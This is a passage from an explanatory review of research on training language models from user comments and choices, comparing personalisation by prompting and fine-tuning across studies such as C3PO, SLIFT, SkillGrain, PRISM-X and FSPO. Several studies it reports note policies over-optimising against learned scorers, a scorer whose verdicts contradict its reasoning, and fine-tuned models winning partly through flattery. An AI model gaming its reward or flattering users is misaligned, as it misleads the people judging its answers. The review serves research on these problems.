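Fresh critiques also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted the policy from scratch, the second- and third-round scorers recovered the full gap, but the first-round scorer, which had learned only from critiques of the original model's stories, did not.

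The result most relevant to written feedback comes from a scorer trained on the expert's numerical scores without the critiques. Although it had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the scorer back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

Ye and Benton used context distillation to train the scorer to grade a story as it would with an expert's critique in its prompt. The scorer did equally well whether the prompt had included the expert's score along with the critique or only the critique. A long critique usually makes clear how good a story is, so it still conveyed the expert's verdict without the score. A user who explains what she thinks of an answer probably doesn't need to rate it too.

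### Why words might make a scorer harder to fool

Training can over-optimise against a scorer even when the scorer is accurate on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, points out that training can concentrate the language model on answers that the scorer rates far too highly.

Ye and Benton's own analysis shows how agreement can mislead. Let A be the amount by which an answer's score exceeds the average for answers to the same prompt. If training raises each answer's probability in proportion to the scorer's A, one step changes the expert's average score by roughly

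$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{scorer}}\,A_{\text{expert}}\big]$$

where η is the size of the step. By this formula, the policy should improve whenever the scorer and the expert tend to favour the same answers. In practice the estimates were too optimistic, and they usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. One possible reason is that stories can fail suddenly, by becoming incoherent or far too long.

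Written reasons could rule out scoring rules that fit the ratings only by coincidence. Suppose the engineer gives 30 points to long, basic answers and 90 to short, advanced ones. A scorer trained only on these numbers can fit them perfectly with the rule that shorter is better. If it does, it will give top marks to a 20-word answer that leaves the query as slow as before. The comment "I already know the basics" adds a second criterion, whether the answer skips the basics, which still applies when the policy starts writing answers unlike any she has rated.

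This is plausible, but Ye and Benton's comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. The scorer can learn from hundreds of tokens in a critique but only one number in a score. The numbers-only scorer also needed a new output layer, whereas the others could use the model's existing ability to discuss stories.

The scorers trained on text could also reason before choosing a score. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained scorer reasoned too and recovered only 8% of the gap on stories. *Think Twice* (2025) likewise found that scorers that write a critique first don't consistently beat those that output a number directly. But training may work better when the scorer can use what it learned to reason before scoring.

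### Tests with human critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, removed the difference in reasoning by having both scorers write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Both earned a reward for choosing the answer that people preferred, and one earned a bonus if its critique also made the same main points as a human annotator's. The bonus addresses the problem that a scorer with two options is often right by luck. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a quarter of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

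The bonus raised average accuracy by 1.9 points. (The paper's averages differ by 3.2 points, but they cover different sets of benchmarks.) The effect on a policy was larger. After 100 steps of training with each scorer, LLM judges preferred answers from the policy trained with the scorer that had learned from human critiques in 52.3% of comparisons, and answers from the other policy in 39.4%. The preferred policy's answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the result.

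*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) ran a similar comparison and also found gains, notably on code. It warns against rewarding the reasoning alone, because a scorer that wasn't rewarded for correct verdicts learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports less encouraging results. It trained two models on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

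| What the scorer learned from | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewards for correct verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| The same, plus a bonus for similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| The same, plus checks against a list of points to cover | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating the critiques made the smaller model worse, and Wang and colleagues' bonus made almost no difference to either model. Li and colleagues gained about three points with their own method, which trains a helper model to list what a good critique of any two answers should cover. However, a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the helper's training lists from the human critiques, so some of the improvement may come from that model.

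Imitation probably worked better for Ye and Benton because their scorer had to match the same grader who wrote its training data. Li and colleagues' critiques came from many annotators, and most of their benchmarks recorded the preferences of people who hadn't written the critiques. Ye and Benton's success is therefore better evidence that imitation can teach a scorer one grader's standards than that it can teach what people in general prefer.

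### From one expert to one user

An individual user is also a single grader, and the expert in the story task even had stated tastes, including a dislike of clichés and open philosophising. But the expert gave far more feedback than any user would. Even the smaller runs began with 3,000 long critiques. The engineer would need more than eight years to write that many comments at one a day, and her comments are only about eight words long. A rubric needs only ten critiques, but Ye and Benton picked the best of 20 rubrics by checking them against the expert's grades for another 800 stories.

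The expert's judgements were somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points when it graded the same story repeatedly. Ye and Benton still regard it as a simplification of a real expert's preferences. The expert also assessed whatever answers they chose, good and bad, whereas the engineer mostly writes when something annoys her. A scorer trained on her complaints would have few examples of what she likes. She would also have to keep commenting as the policy changed, because the first-round scorer wasn't good enough by itself.

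No person checked the results, either. The model that wrote the critiques also judged the final stories and plans, so a high score means that the policy had learned to produce work that this model rates highly. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. The gap between 35% and 80% is too wide to be chance variation between runs, but a modest difference between learning from critiques alone and from critiques with scores could easily have gone unnoticed.

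A personal scorer would therefore need most of its training data to come from other people. Sumers and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They trained a neural network on messages from many teachers, who valued different shapes, and then paired it with new teachers. The network learned what each new teacher valued from at most ten rounds of messages and earned 35.0% of the maximum score. The sentiment-based program, which had built-in assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid, still scored higher.

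## How widely a comment should apply

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and then replies that it should be vegan. The user may be vegan or may just have a vegan guest that evening, and the reply would be the same either way. Before training on the reply, the operator has to decide which users and which of their future requests it should affect.

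So a comment's scope has two dimensions, the requests it covers and the people it covers. Feedback on a recipe could fall into any of four cells:

| | This request only | Later requests too |
|---|---|---|
| **This user only** | Her guest tonight is vegan | She is vegan |
| **Every user** | The recipe leaves out how long to boil the pasta | The chatbot keeps giving oven temperatures without units |

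If the operator applies one user's request for vegan recipes to everyone, other users get carbonara recipes without eggs. If the operator applies it to all of her own requests, she gets a vegan menu even when she is planning her father's barbecue. If the operator applies it too narrowly, she has to repeat herself.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted only comments that would improve an answer for everybody. They took negative comments from real conversations and had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each should apply to all future users who ask the same question. It judged that 47.9% should. A human annotator checked 165 of its decisions and marked 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, but didn't know enough about the subject to judge the other 6.7%.

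The figure depends partly on the filter's instructions, which give "Make it shorter" as an example of a purely subjective comment, so the filter would probably reject the database engineer's "Too long, and I already know the basics". If the filter's decisions are about right, roughly half of negative comments concern one person's tastes or circumstances. Personalisation needs the comments about tastes, but the filter didn't separate them from those about circumstances.

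### Keeping a comment within its limits

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied overgeneralisation, in which a model applies a comment to requests that the user didn't have in mind. Their method, C3PO, starts from a comment that already states a rule, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request the comment might affect. It writes some requests inside the comment's scope and others that look similar but fall just outside it. Unrelated requests come from an existing dataset.
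2. The model answers all of these requests without seeing the comment.
3. For the requests inside the scope, the model revises its answers to follow the comment, and each revision forms a preference pair with the original.
4. The model trains on the pairs, with a penalty for changing its answers to the other requests.

One of their comments asks for nothing but a code snippet in reply to specific Python questions. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is inside its scope, "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is near it, and "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is well outside. The loss is

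$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

The DPO term trains the model to make the change. The SFT terms use the model's own original answers as targets, so the loss rises if those answers become less probable. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of this penalty.

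Stephan and colleagues tested 100 comments, half written by GPT-4, on a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. GPT-4 also did most of the scoring. In the table, the in-scope score measures how much better the answers followed the comment than the original model's answers did, with a maximum of 1. The out-of-scope score measures how much the answers changed where the comment shouldn't apply, so lower is better.

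| Method | Inside the scope | Outside the scope | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| SFT on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO without the penalty | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

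The prompted model followed comments best where they applied, but it also changed many answers where they didn't, even though it was told to use the comment only when relevant. C3PO removed most of these unwanted changes but lost about a sixth of the improvement where comments applied. A stricter penalty, which discouraged any change to the model's whole probability distribution on unrelated requests, made the model follow comments much less where they did apply.

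These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 and 2024, but C3PO's design is still useful. It trains a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each comment. In ten trials, Stephan and colleagues added together the adapters for two comments, and the model followed both about as well as it had followed each alone. An operator could therefore load the engineer's adapters only when she uses the chatbot, so her comments would never affect anyone else.

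C3PO still requires a decision about which requests a comment covers. The comments in the study were all meant for particular contexts, and many specified the context. The engineer's comment doesn't, so GPT-4 would have to guess whether it applies to a question about tax law, and the model would then be trained to follow that guess.

Newer models still overgeneralise from preferences in their prompts. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations, written with the help of GPT-5.5. Within each pair, the user's stored preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation she can afford it, and in the other she has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. In the second situation, Claude Opus 5 told her to skip the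 urn and visit another shop later.

Eight recent models used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs, and got both answers right in only 3.6% to 18.3%. Even on pairs where a model had picked suitable answers to both situations from a list, it used the preference in both of its own answers at least 71.8% of the time. A stricter prompt explaining that a true preference may not apply raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct pairs from 17.9% to 26.8%. A language model graded the answers. The situations were designed to be difficult, so everyday error rates are probably lower. *OP-Bench* (2026) suggests one cause, finding that the models it tested gave more attention to stored memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

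### Separating requirements from refinements

A single comment can contain several points with different scopes. SLIFT, the variant of hindsight self-distillation proposed by Li and colleagues, therefore splits each comment into parts before training on it. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy request x, and V(x; c) the answers in that set that also do what part c of the comment asks. The model being trained gives each part one of three labels:

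- **Fix**, a requirement of the task: V(x; c) = V(x). Every fully satisfactory answer does what c asks, so an answer that doesn't is wrong or incomplete.
- **Spec**, an optional refinement: ∅ ≠ V(x; c) ⊊ V(x). Some satisfactory answers do what c asks and others don't.
- **Null**, nothing to learn: c is too vague, conflicts with the request or asks for something separate.

"It should be vegan" is a refinement, because a recipe with cheese is a satisfactory answer to someone who asked only for pasta. "Too long" is also a refinement unless the request set a limit. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of parts as requirements, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as nothing to learn. A stronger model agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels it checked in samples from Qwen3-8B and a second model.

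The method trains one adapter, the Generalist, on requirements and another, the Specialist, on refinements. The Generalist learns by hindsight self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. The Specialist reads a request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or writes a short instruction for improving it, which the Generalist follows once.

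Li and colleagues first trained models on comments from simulated users and tested them on new requests. They compared SLIFT with other training methods, with adding five retrieved past exchanges to the prompt, and with four systems that organise past exchanges into a memory. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.17 | 49.81 |
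| Retrieval by keywords | 48.95 | 49.56 |
| Retrieval by meaning | 48.83 | 49.42 |
| A-Mem | 47.46 | 48.10 |
| ReMem | 46.44 | 46.92 |
| MemOS | 46.26 | 46.96 |
| MemoryOS | 43.01 | 43.44 |
| SFT on revised answers | 48.63 | 49.26 |
| DPO | 47.81 | 48.41 |
| SDPO on the whole comment | 49.56 | 48.69 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.88 | 51.42 |
| SLIFT | 55.85 | 53.22 |

None of the retrieval or memory systems beat the original model on average, which shows that comments on old requests can be a distraction when they appear in the prompt with a new request. The results don't show that training on a comment works better than putting it in the prompt, because none of these systems received SLIFT's sorted requirements and refinements.

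Removing parts of SLIFT shows how much scope matters. When Li and colleagues trained the Generalist on refinements as well as requirements, the average fell to 52.28 for Qwen and 51.05 for Ministral. Discarding the refinements gave nearly the same results (51.88 and 51.42), so the refinements helped little when the model learned them as default behaviour. Giving each comment a single label reduced the averages to 52.95 and 51.30, and labelling the parts without looking at the request reduced them to 51.07 and 50.74.

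The Specialist also had to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. Without examples of such answers, the models trained on real comments did much worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Qwen's score fell from 86.44 to 72.18 and Ministral's from 69.71 to 57.63, both well below the original models' scores.

With real comments, the full method raised Qwen's IFEval score from 82.55 to 86.44 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 44.51 to 47.68. Ministral gained 3.8 and 2.5 points on the same tests. SFT, DPO and SDPO all lowered both scores on both models. Kleine Buening and colleagues had found that SDPO improved Qwen3-8B on both tests, but they selected different conversations, and Li and colleagues trained only an adapter. On new requests from the same source as the training data, SLIFT's win rate against the logged answers rose by little more than a point.

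Real users' comments are harder to use than simulated ones. Li and colleagues call a comment fully usable if it concerns the answer, helps to diagnose a problem, is specific and can be acted on. They found that 97.0% of simulated users' comments were fully usable, compared with 50.4% of real users' comments. Matching the kinds of task barely narrowed the gap, to 96.7% against 54.0%. Many real comments were too vague. While 73.2% were about the answer, only 54.9% were also specific.

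SLIFT limits which requests a comment affects, but not which people, since everyone shares the same two adapters. The Specialist's instructions also forbid it to assume preferences that aren't visible in the request or the answer. In one example, it shortened an email to a manager and put two questions in bullet points, on the grounds that managers are busy. It could learn from the engineer's comment that experts often want short answers, but not that she in particular wants them.

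### Learning what to keep in a profile

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Keep*, make the opposite choice with SkillGrain, published in October. It writes what it learns about each user into a separate profile and trains a model to decide what belongs there. The model splits a comment into rules a₁, a₂ and so on, and gives each a label z, which is 1 if the rule should carry over to other topics and 0 if not. It then adds the rules labelled 1 to the old profile s:

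$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \{a_k : z_k = 1\}$$

If a user comments "Make this shorter. Include Paris and the Louvre naturally", the model should keep the first sentence in the user's profile and drop the second. Training rewards the model separately for stating a rule correctly and for deciding correctly whether to keep it. The same model also learns to write with the profile in its prompt.

The tests covered five writing tasks, including emails and restaurant reviews. The model hadn't trained on two of the five. Each user had five earlier pieces of writing, most of them real. The comments were simulated. A program compared a draft with the user's usual style and the facts of the request, and a language model put the differences into words. The final score averages four automatic checks: length, use of the first person, one other habit of style, and whether the text included details from unrelated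 requests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 70.38 | 73.11 | 77.02 |
| Comment copied into the next prompt | 70.33 | 71.20 | 71.97 |
| SkillGrain's procedure by prompting alone | 69.40 | 70.90 | 77.24 |
| Training only the writing of answers | 79.97 | 82.20 | 85.47 |
| Strongest competing method | 80.35 | 82.89 | 85.97 |
| SkillGrain | 81.96 | 84.02 | 87.29 |

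SkillGrain beat the strongest competitor by 1.61, 1.13 and 1.32 points. Prompting an untrained model to split comments and choose rules in the same way did worse than having no profile on two models and only 0.22 points better on the third. Copying the whole comment into the next prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's score by five points, which supports the idea that only selected parts of a comment should carry over.

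However, training only the writing of answers achieved all but about two points of SkillGrain's improvement over an untrained model, so most of the improvement doesn't come from better selection. The models are also small, and a larger one might select rules well without training. On the two unfamiliar tasks, 80% to 82% of the rules that SkillGrain kept were reusable, so nearly one in five should not have been in the profile.

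### One comment under three methods

Suppose the engineer had pasted her database schema into her request and replied to the answer with "The index is on customer_id. Too long, and I already know the basics. Now draft the ticket." Nobody has tested this, but each method's rules suggest what would happen.

| Part of the comment | C3PO | SLIFT | SkillGrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index is on customer_id | Has no step for rejecting it as a rule | Trains the shared model to get such details right | Drops it |
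| Too long, and I already know the basics | Trains her adapter, within a scope that GPT-4 guesses | May shorten answers for anyone whose request suggests expertise | Adds it to her profile |
| Now draft the ticket | Has no step for rejecting it as a rule | Learns nothing | Drops it |

SkillGrain comes closest to what she would want, but its label only records whether a rule carries over, not how far. "Skip the basics" would enter her profile without the words "about databases". The model would then have to infer that the rule doesn't cover tax law, which is the kind of judgement models made badly in PairPref.

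The vegan comment is harder for all three. C3PO would probably apply it to every recipe. SLIFT would apply it only if the next request gave some sign that the user wanted vegan food. Under SkillGrain's instructions, requests to add or remove specific content don't carry over, so it might well drop the comment, which would be wrong if the user is vegan.

The operator would learn more from her next recipe request than from rereading this comment. Suppose that 30% of people who ask for a vegan version are vegan, that vegans say so in 90% of their later recipe requests, and that other people do so in 10%. If she mentions it again in her next request, the probability that she is vegan rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If she doesn't, it falls to about 5%. This works only while the chatbot still offers her dishes with meat or cheese. Once it gives her vegan recipes automatically, she has no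 reason to bring it up, so the operator can infer very little from her silence. The operator could also ask her whether she is vegan.

### When a user changes her mind

Suppose the engineer moves to a team that uses an unfamiliar database and now wants the basics explained. With C3PO, the operator could remove the adapter trained on her old comment if it had recorded which one that was. Adding a second adapter trained on the opposite comment might only partly cancel the first. Stephan and colleagues didn't test contradictory comments.

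SLIFT stores nothing about the individual user that could be undone. If it had wrongly learned to treat a refinement as a requirement, only further training could correct it, and that would affect every user. Li and colleagues trained in two rounds and found further gains in the second, but the simulated users weren't reversing their earlier comments.

SkillGrain's formula adds rules but never removes them. If a user first asked the model to skip the basics and later asked it to explain them, her profile would contain both rules, and the model would have to guess that the later one replaces the earlier one. Wang and colleagues tested only two rounds of comments, which is too few to show how a profile performs as rules accumulate.

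Rules stored as text are easy to edit if the system allows it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns corrections to a coding agent into rules with conditions and exceptions, such as "only in this project", without changing the model's weights. Later comments can revise or replace a rule, but the system deletes one only if the user explicitly retracts it. If the scope of a correction is unclear, the rule stays inactive. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested these updates mainly in controlled checks, and not over long periods in which users repeatedly changed their preferences.

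Users may not make the corrections either. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents represent people in group discussions. Of 91 real users who had submitted an opinion through an agent, only 8 revised one. A revision also didn't show whether the user had changed her mind or the agent had misrepresented her from the start.

A third possibility is that the old comment was right but its scope was too wide. If the engineer asks about tax and replies "More background, please", she may still need no background on indexes. A system that treats her reply as a change of mind will start explaining indexes to her again.

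## Prompting with feedback compared with training on it

Commercial assistants mostly personalise through the prompt. In the two common arrangements that *PRISM-X* describes, users write standing instructions themselves, or a memory system retrieves and summarises their earlier conversations. The assistant receives this text with each new request, and the model's weights are the same for everyone. The engineer's "Too long, and I already know the basics" might become a line such as "Prefers short answers; experienced with databases".

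### The case for prompting alone

The argument for stopping there is short:

1. A capable model can follow any preference that someone has written down.
2. Users' comments are written down.
3. A model that reads a user's comments can therefore do anything that training on them would teach it.
4. Training adds nothing but cost.

Context distillation gives some reason to expect that training on feedback won't do better than prompting with it, since the trained model normally can't outperform the prompted model it imitates. Training should do better only if it draws on something the prompt leaves out, or if the model makes poor use of what the prompt contains.

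An engineer's comment "Too long" doesn't specify how long an answer should be, though her reactions to twenty more answers would show it. But a model that can follow a clear instruction may not be able to infer from many past reactions what someone would want today.

### Long histories and crowded profiles

A user who comments often soon produces more text than an operator wants to paste into every prompt, so the operator needs a summary. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much is lost by summarising. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each user's whole history into a profile, then gave the profile to another model. On PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of conversations with simulated users, that model had to pick which of four answers suited the user.

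The profiles made from the history kept only 34% of the preferences that the questions depended on. A model that used all of these and guessed on the other questions would get about half the questions right (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5). Qwen3-8B averaged about 32%, compared with 25% for guessing alone, so it probably missed many of the preferences that the profiles did contain.

When Liu and colleagues used a standard keyword search to retrieve only the relevant parts of the profile, scores fell by an average of 3.5 points across 13 tasks and three models, compared with using the whole profile. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at choosing a work email dropped from 46.7% to 35.8%. A keyword search can easily miss a relevant preference that shares no words with the request. Similarly, Li and colleagues compared memory systems and found that none beat a model with no memory.

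Conflicting comments should be harder still, but these results don't cover them. For the main experiment, the researchers merged the histories of pairs of users and left out pairs whose preferences openly conflicted.

Stronger models also have trouble using profiles. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese chatbot. Each assistant answered with and without a profile of the user, which included details such as age group, region, education, device price and how often they clicked like or dislike. A reward model given the profile preferred the answer written with it only 45.2% of the time. The reward model was fairly reliable, since on a separate test it agreed with real users' choices 82% of the time, compared with 83% for human annotators.

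The average combines users for whom the profile improved answers with users for whom it made them worse. Answers written with the profile won 63% of comparisons for users whom the researchers classed as expressive and 61% for those classed as critical. They won 44% for lenient users, who mostly clicked like, and under 40% for people who seldom or never gave feedback. The profile was also less useful later in a conversation. Answers written with it won 50.2% of comparisons when there were no earlier messages and 41.2% when there were, perhaps because the earlier messages already contained much of what the profile could add.

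GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that benefited in every group of users. It was also the only one that didn't systematically shorten its answers when it had a profile, and the assistants that shortened their answers most lost most often. The others may have personalised their answers by changing the style, and cut content that people needed. But a judge that prefers long answers would produce the same pattern.

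None of this refutes prompting with comments. A sentence in a user's own words is better evidence of how she wants a slow query explained than her age and phone, which reveal very little. But the first premise of the argument is too strong. Models follow a short, explicit rule fairly well, although those tested on PairPref often applied a true preference where it didn't belong. Models do much worse when they have to find the relevant preference in a long profile.

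### Preferences that appear only in choices

The engineer never said that she likes examples in SQL. If she chose between answers fifty times, she would probably pick the ones with SQL examples, and a model could learn the preference from her choices.

In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) compared ways of using such choices. In one of their two datasets, eight simulated users each picked the best of four answers to 100 questions. The users covered every combination of three preferences: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 50 of each user's choices to learn from and then answered new questions. An LLM judge compared its answers with those the same model gave without the choices.

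| How Llama used the 50 choices | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Similar questions retrieved into the prompt | 66.8% |
| All the choices in the prompt | 66.3% |
| The same, describing the user before answering | 70.3% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 68.3% |
| DPO | 75.8% |
| FaST | 73.8% |

FaST starts by having GPT-4o list 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour. A small model scores every answer y to a question x on each feature f, which gives φ_f(x, y). FaST then learns how much user u cares about each feature and adds up the scores:

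$$R_u(x, y) = \sum_{f=1}^{20} \lambda_{u,f}\,\phi_f(x, y)$$

At this stage, it learns nothing about the user except the weights λ. Llama then generates several answers to each question, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely.

Training beat prompting by a few points here when both had the same choices to learn from. The gap was smaller on the other dataset, where the users were characters in a fantasy game. FaST won 80.5% of comparisons there, and the best prompting method won 79.2%.

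In the game, training also produced actions that suited one character better than those in the training data. The character, Grog, is an aggressive barbarian, but GPT-4o wrote all the actions he could choose from, and they seem to have been too restrained for him. The actions he chose scored only 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited him. After training on those choices, Llama's own suggestions scored 3.30. FaST had probably learned from his choices that he preferred directness, and could then reward actions more direct than any GPT-4o had written.

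Written descriptions of users still helped more than their choices did. When GPT-4o had a written description of each user in the first dataset, it won 95.8% of comparisons with the unpersonalised Llama. Part of that gap comes from GPT-4o being a much stronger model, but an operator's realistic alternative to training a small model for each user is often to prompt a large one.

### Four models judged by the people they were meant to suit

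*PRISM-X* provides the best evidence from real individuals. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the ratings in the original PRISM dataset, then had the 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, compare four models without knowing which was which:

- **Original:** Llama 3.1 8B with no further training.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model after DPO on everyone's ratings.
- **Individual fine-tuning:** the same model after DPO on the same ratings, with ten extra vectors for each user.
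- **Prompting:** the original model, or a version with 70 billion weights, with information about the user in its prompt.

The ten vectors go in front of the prompt, where ten tokens would otherwise be, but they don't correspond to any words. Together they form a block e_u, which for user u is a mixture of ten shared blocks V₁ to V₁₀:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k} V_k$$

Only the weights w_{u,k} differ between people, so this model stores ten numbers about each person. Half of the training objective used each person's own vectors and the other half a generic set, which the model can use for people it has no ratings from.

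The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of prompt. One contained only demographic details such as age, gender and education. The other also included the participant's written statement about how an AI should behave, along with a profile that GPT-4o wrote from their earlier conversations, ratings and comments.

Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw all four models' answers side by side and chose the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Afterwards, they ranked and rated the models and named the most they would hypothetically pay per week for each. The table shows ratings and payments relative to the original model, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

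| Model | Chosen after one answer | Rating | Rating, adjusted for length | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −$0.22 |

Random choice among the four models would give each 25%. Prompting did worse than no personalisation. The ranking stayed the same after the longer conversations, and the fine-tuned models kept their advantage on emotional wellbeing, a topic the original dataset did not cover.

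Nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning came from pooled data. From the rankings, the researchers estimated that the individually tuned model would beat the prompted one 65% of the time but the pooled one only 51% of the time. The difference in how often people ranked each of the two fine-tuned models first narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference in their ratings was significant, but only 1.5 points.

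Ten numbers may be too few to represent someone's tastes, and the PRISM dataset contains only about 45 ratings per person. Another possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that people returned to the same kinds of topics, so the pooled model may already have learned the preferences of people who ask about them.

The prompts also used far more input than the vectors, which took ten positions. The demographic prompt averaged 175 tokens and the richer one 581. The richer prompt had an average rating of 59, about the same as the original model, while the demographic prompt had 52. The demographic details may therefore have caused most of the harm from prompting. But different people saw the two prompts, and the prompts did about equally well in first choices and rankings. Using a larger model didn't help either, as participants chose its first answer less often than the smaller model's.

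### How much of the difference was length

The researchers told every model to keep its answers to around 50 words, but first answers from the fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 from the original model and 262 from the prompted models. The odds that a participant would choose an answer rose by a factor of 1.57 with each extra 100 characters.

Adjusting for length removes most of the differences in first choices. Before the adjustment, the odds of choosing the individually tuned model were 1.46 times those of choosing the original. After it, they were 1.14 times as high, a difference that was only just significant. The odds ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.02 for the pooled model and rose from 0.80 to 0.98 for prompting. In the final rankings, both fine-tuned models still had a small advantage after the adjustment, each with an odds ratio of 1.19.

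*PRISM-X* goes too far in taking the margin that remains for individual fine-tuning as a sign that the vectors capture preferences that "cannot be articulated in natural language". The pooled model, which used no information about individuals, had much of the same margin in ratings and all of it in rankings. The experiment also didn't test whether participants could have described what they liked.

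However, the adjustment treats all effects of length as bias. If a model learned from a user's ratings that she likes thorough answers, and so gave her longer ones, the adjustment would wrongly discount that success.

Profiles may have made answers shorter by repeating an instruction the model already had. In one published example, GPT-4o described a retired man as favouring "informative and concise" answers. Combined with a 50-word limit, that description could easily produce an answer too short to be useful. *UXBench Pro* found the same link between shortened answers and lost comparisons in much newer models, so the problem extends beyond Llama.

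### Ratings on one side, text on the other

In the experiment, the fine-tuned models learned from ratings, while participants' statements and comments went only into the richer prompts. The two approaches therefore differed in information as well as method, so the fine-tuned models' wins can't show whether training on a comment works better than including it in a prompt.

Pooled training also improves answers for reasons unrelated to personalisation, and the prompted models did not receive this training. A pooled model with a profile in its prompt might have beaten all four. The fine-tuned models' answers were also more flattering, and people rewarded this, so part of their lead may not be an improvement.

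The researchers expect prompting to work better with the strongest models and more carefully designed prompts. An operator can conclude from the results that adding a profile to a small model's prompt may make the model worse, and that a diverse set of ratings can improve a model for almost everyone.

### Training a model to use what is in its prompt

An operator can combine the two approaches by keeping each user's information in the prompt and training one shared model to use it better, as SkillGrain does with written rules.

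Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, did this with choices. Each training example puts some of a user's past choices, D_u, in the prompt and asks the model to favour the right answer in a new pair from the same user. With ρ(y) defined as for DPO, but with D_u in the prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The loss is smallest when the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Because every batch contains users with different tastes, the model has to learn to infer each user's tastes from their choices rather than learn a single style.

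There were not enough real people to train on, so the researchers generated over a million choices from simulated users. Some of the initial user descriptions were too vague to decide between two answers, so a user might prefer vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. In those cases, a language model picked an answer at random and added a reason for the choice to the description to keep later choices consistent.

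The table shows how Llama 3.2 3B did on new questions, for 1,500 simulated users. The win rates are against the same model with no training and no information about the user.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Choices in the prompt, SFT on preferred answers | 62.8% |
| Training on everyone's choices, nothing about the user in the prompt | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
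| FSPO, describing the user before answering | 90.3% |
| True description in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |

The last two rows support the case for prompting. After training and a step in which it wrote out what the user seemed to be like, the model only matched an untrained model that had the description from the start, so for these users, training made up for the missing description.

However, the researchers kept adding to each description until it determined the user's choices, which no real person's statement does. A method that learns from real people's choices could therefore outperform a prompt containing everything they have said about themselves, but this study didn't test that.

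Singh and colleagues ran a small study with real people. Twenty-five participants made some choices, which went into the prompt, and then compared answers to 11 questions. They preferred the FSPO model's answers to the original model's 71% of the time, and to those of a model trained by SFT on a variety of viewpoints 72% of the time.

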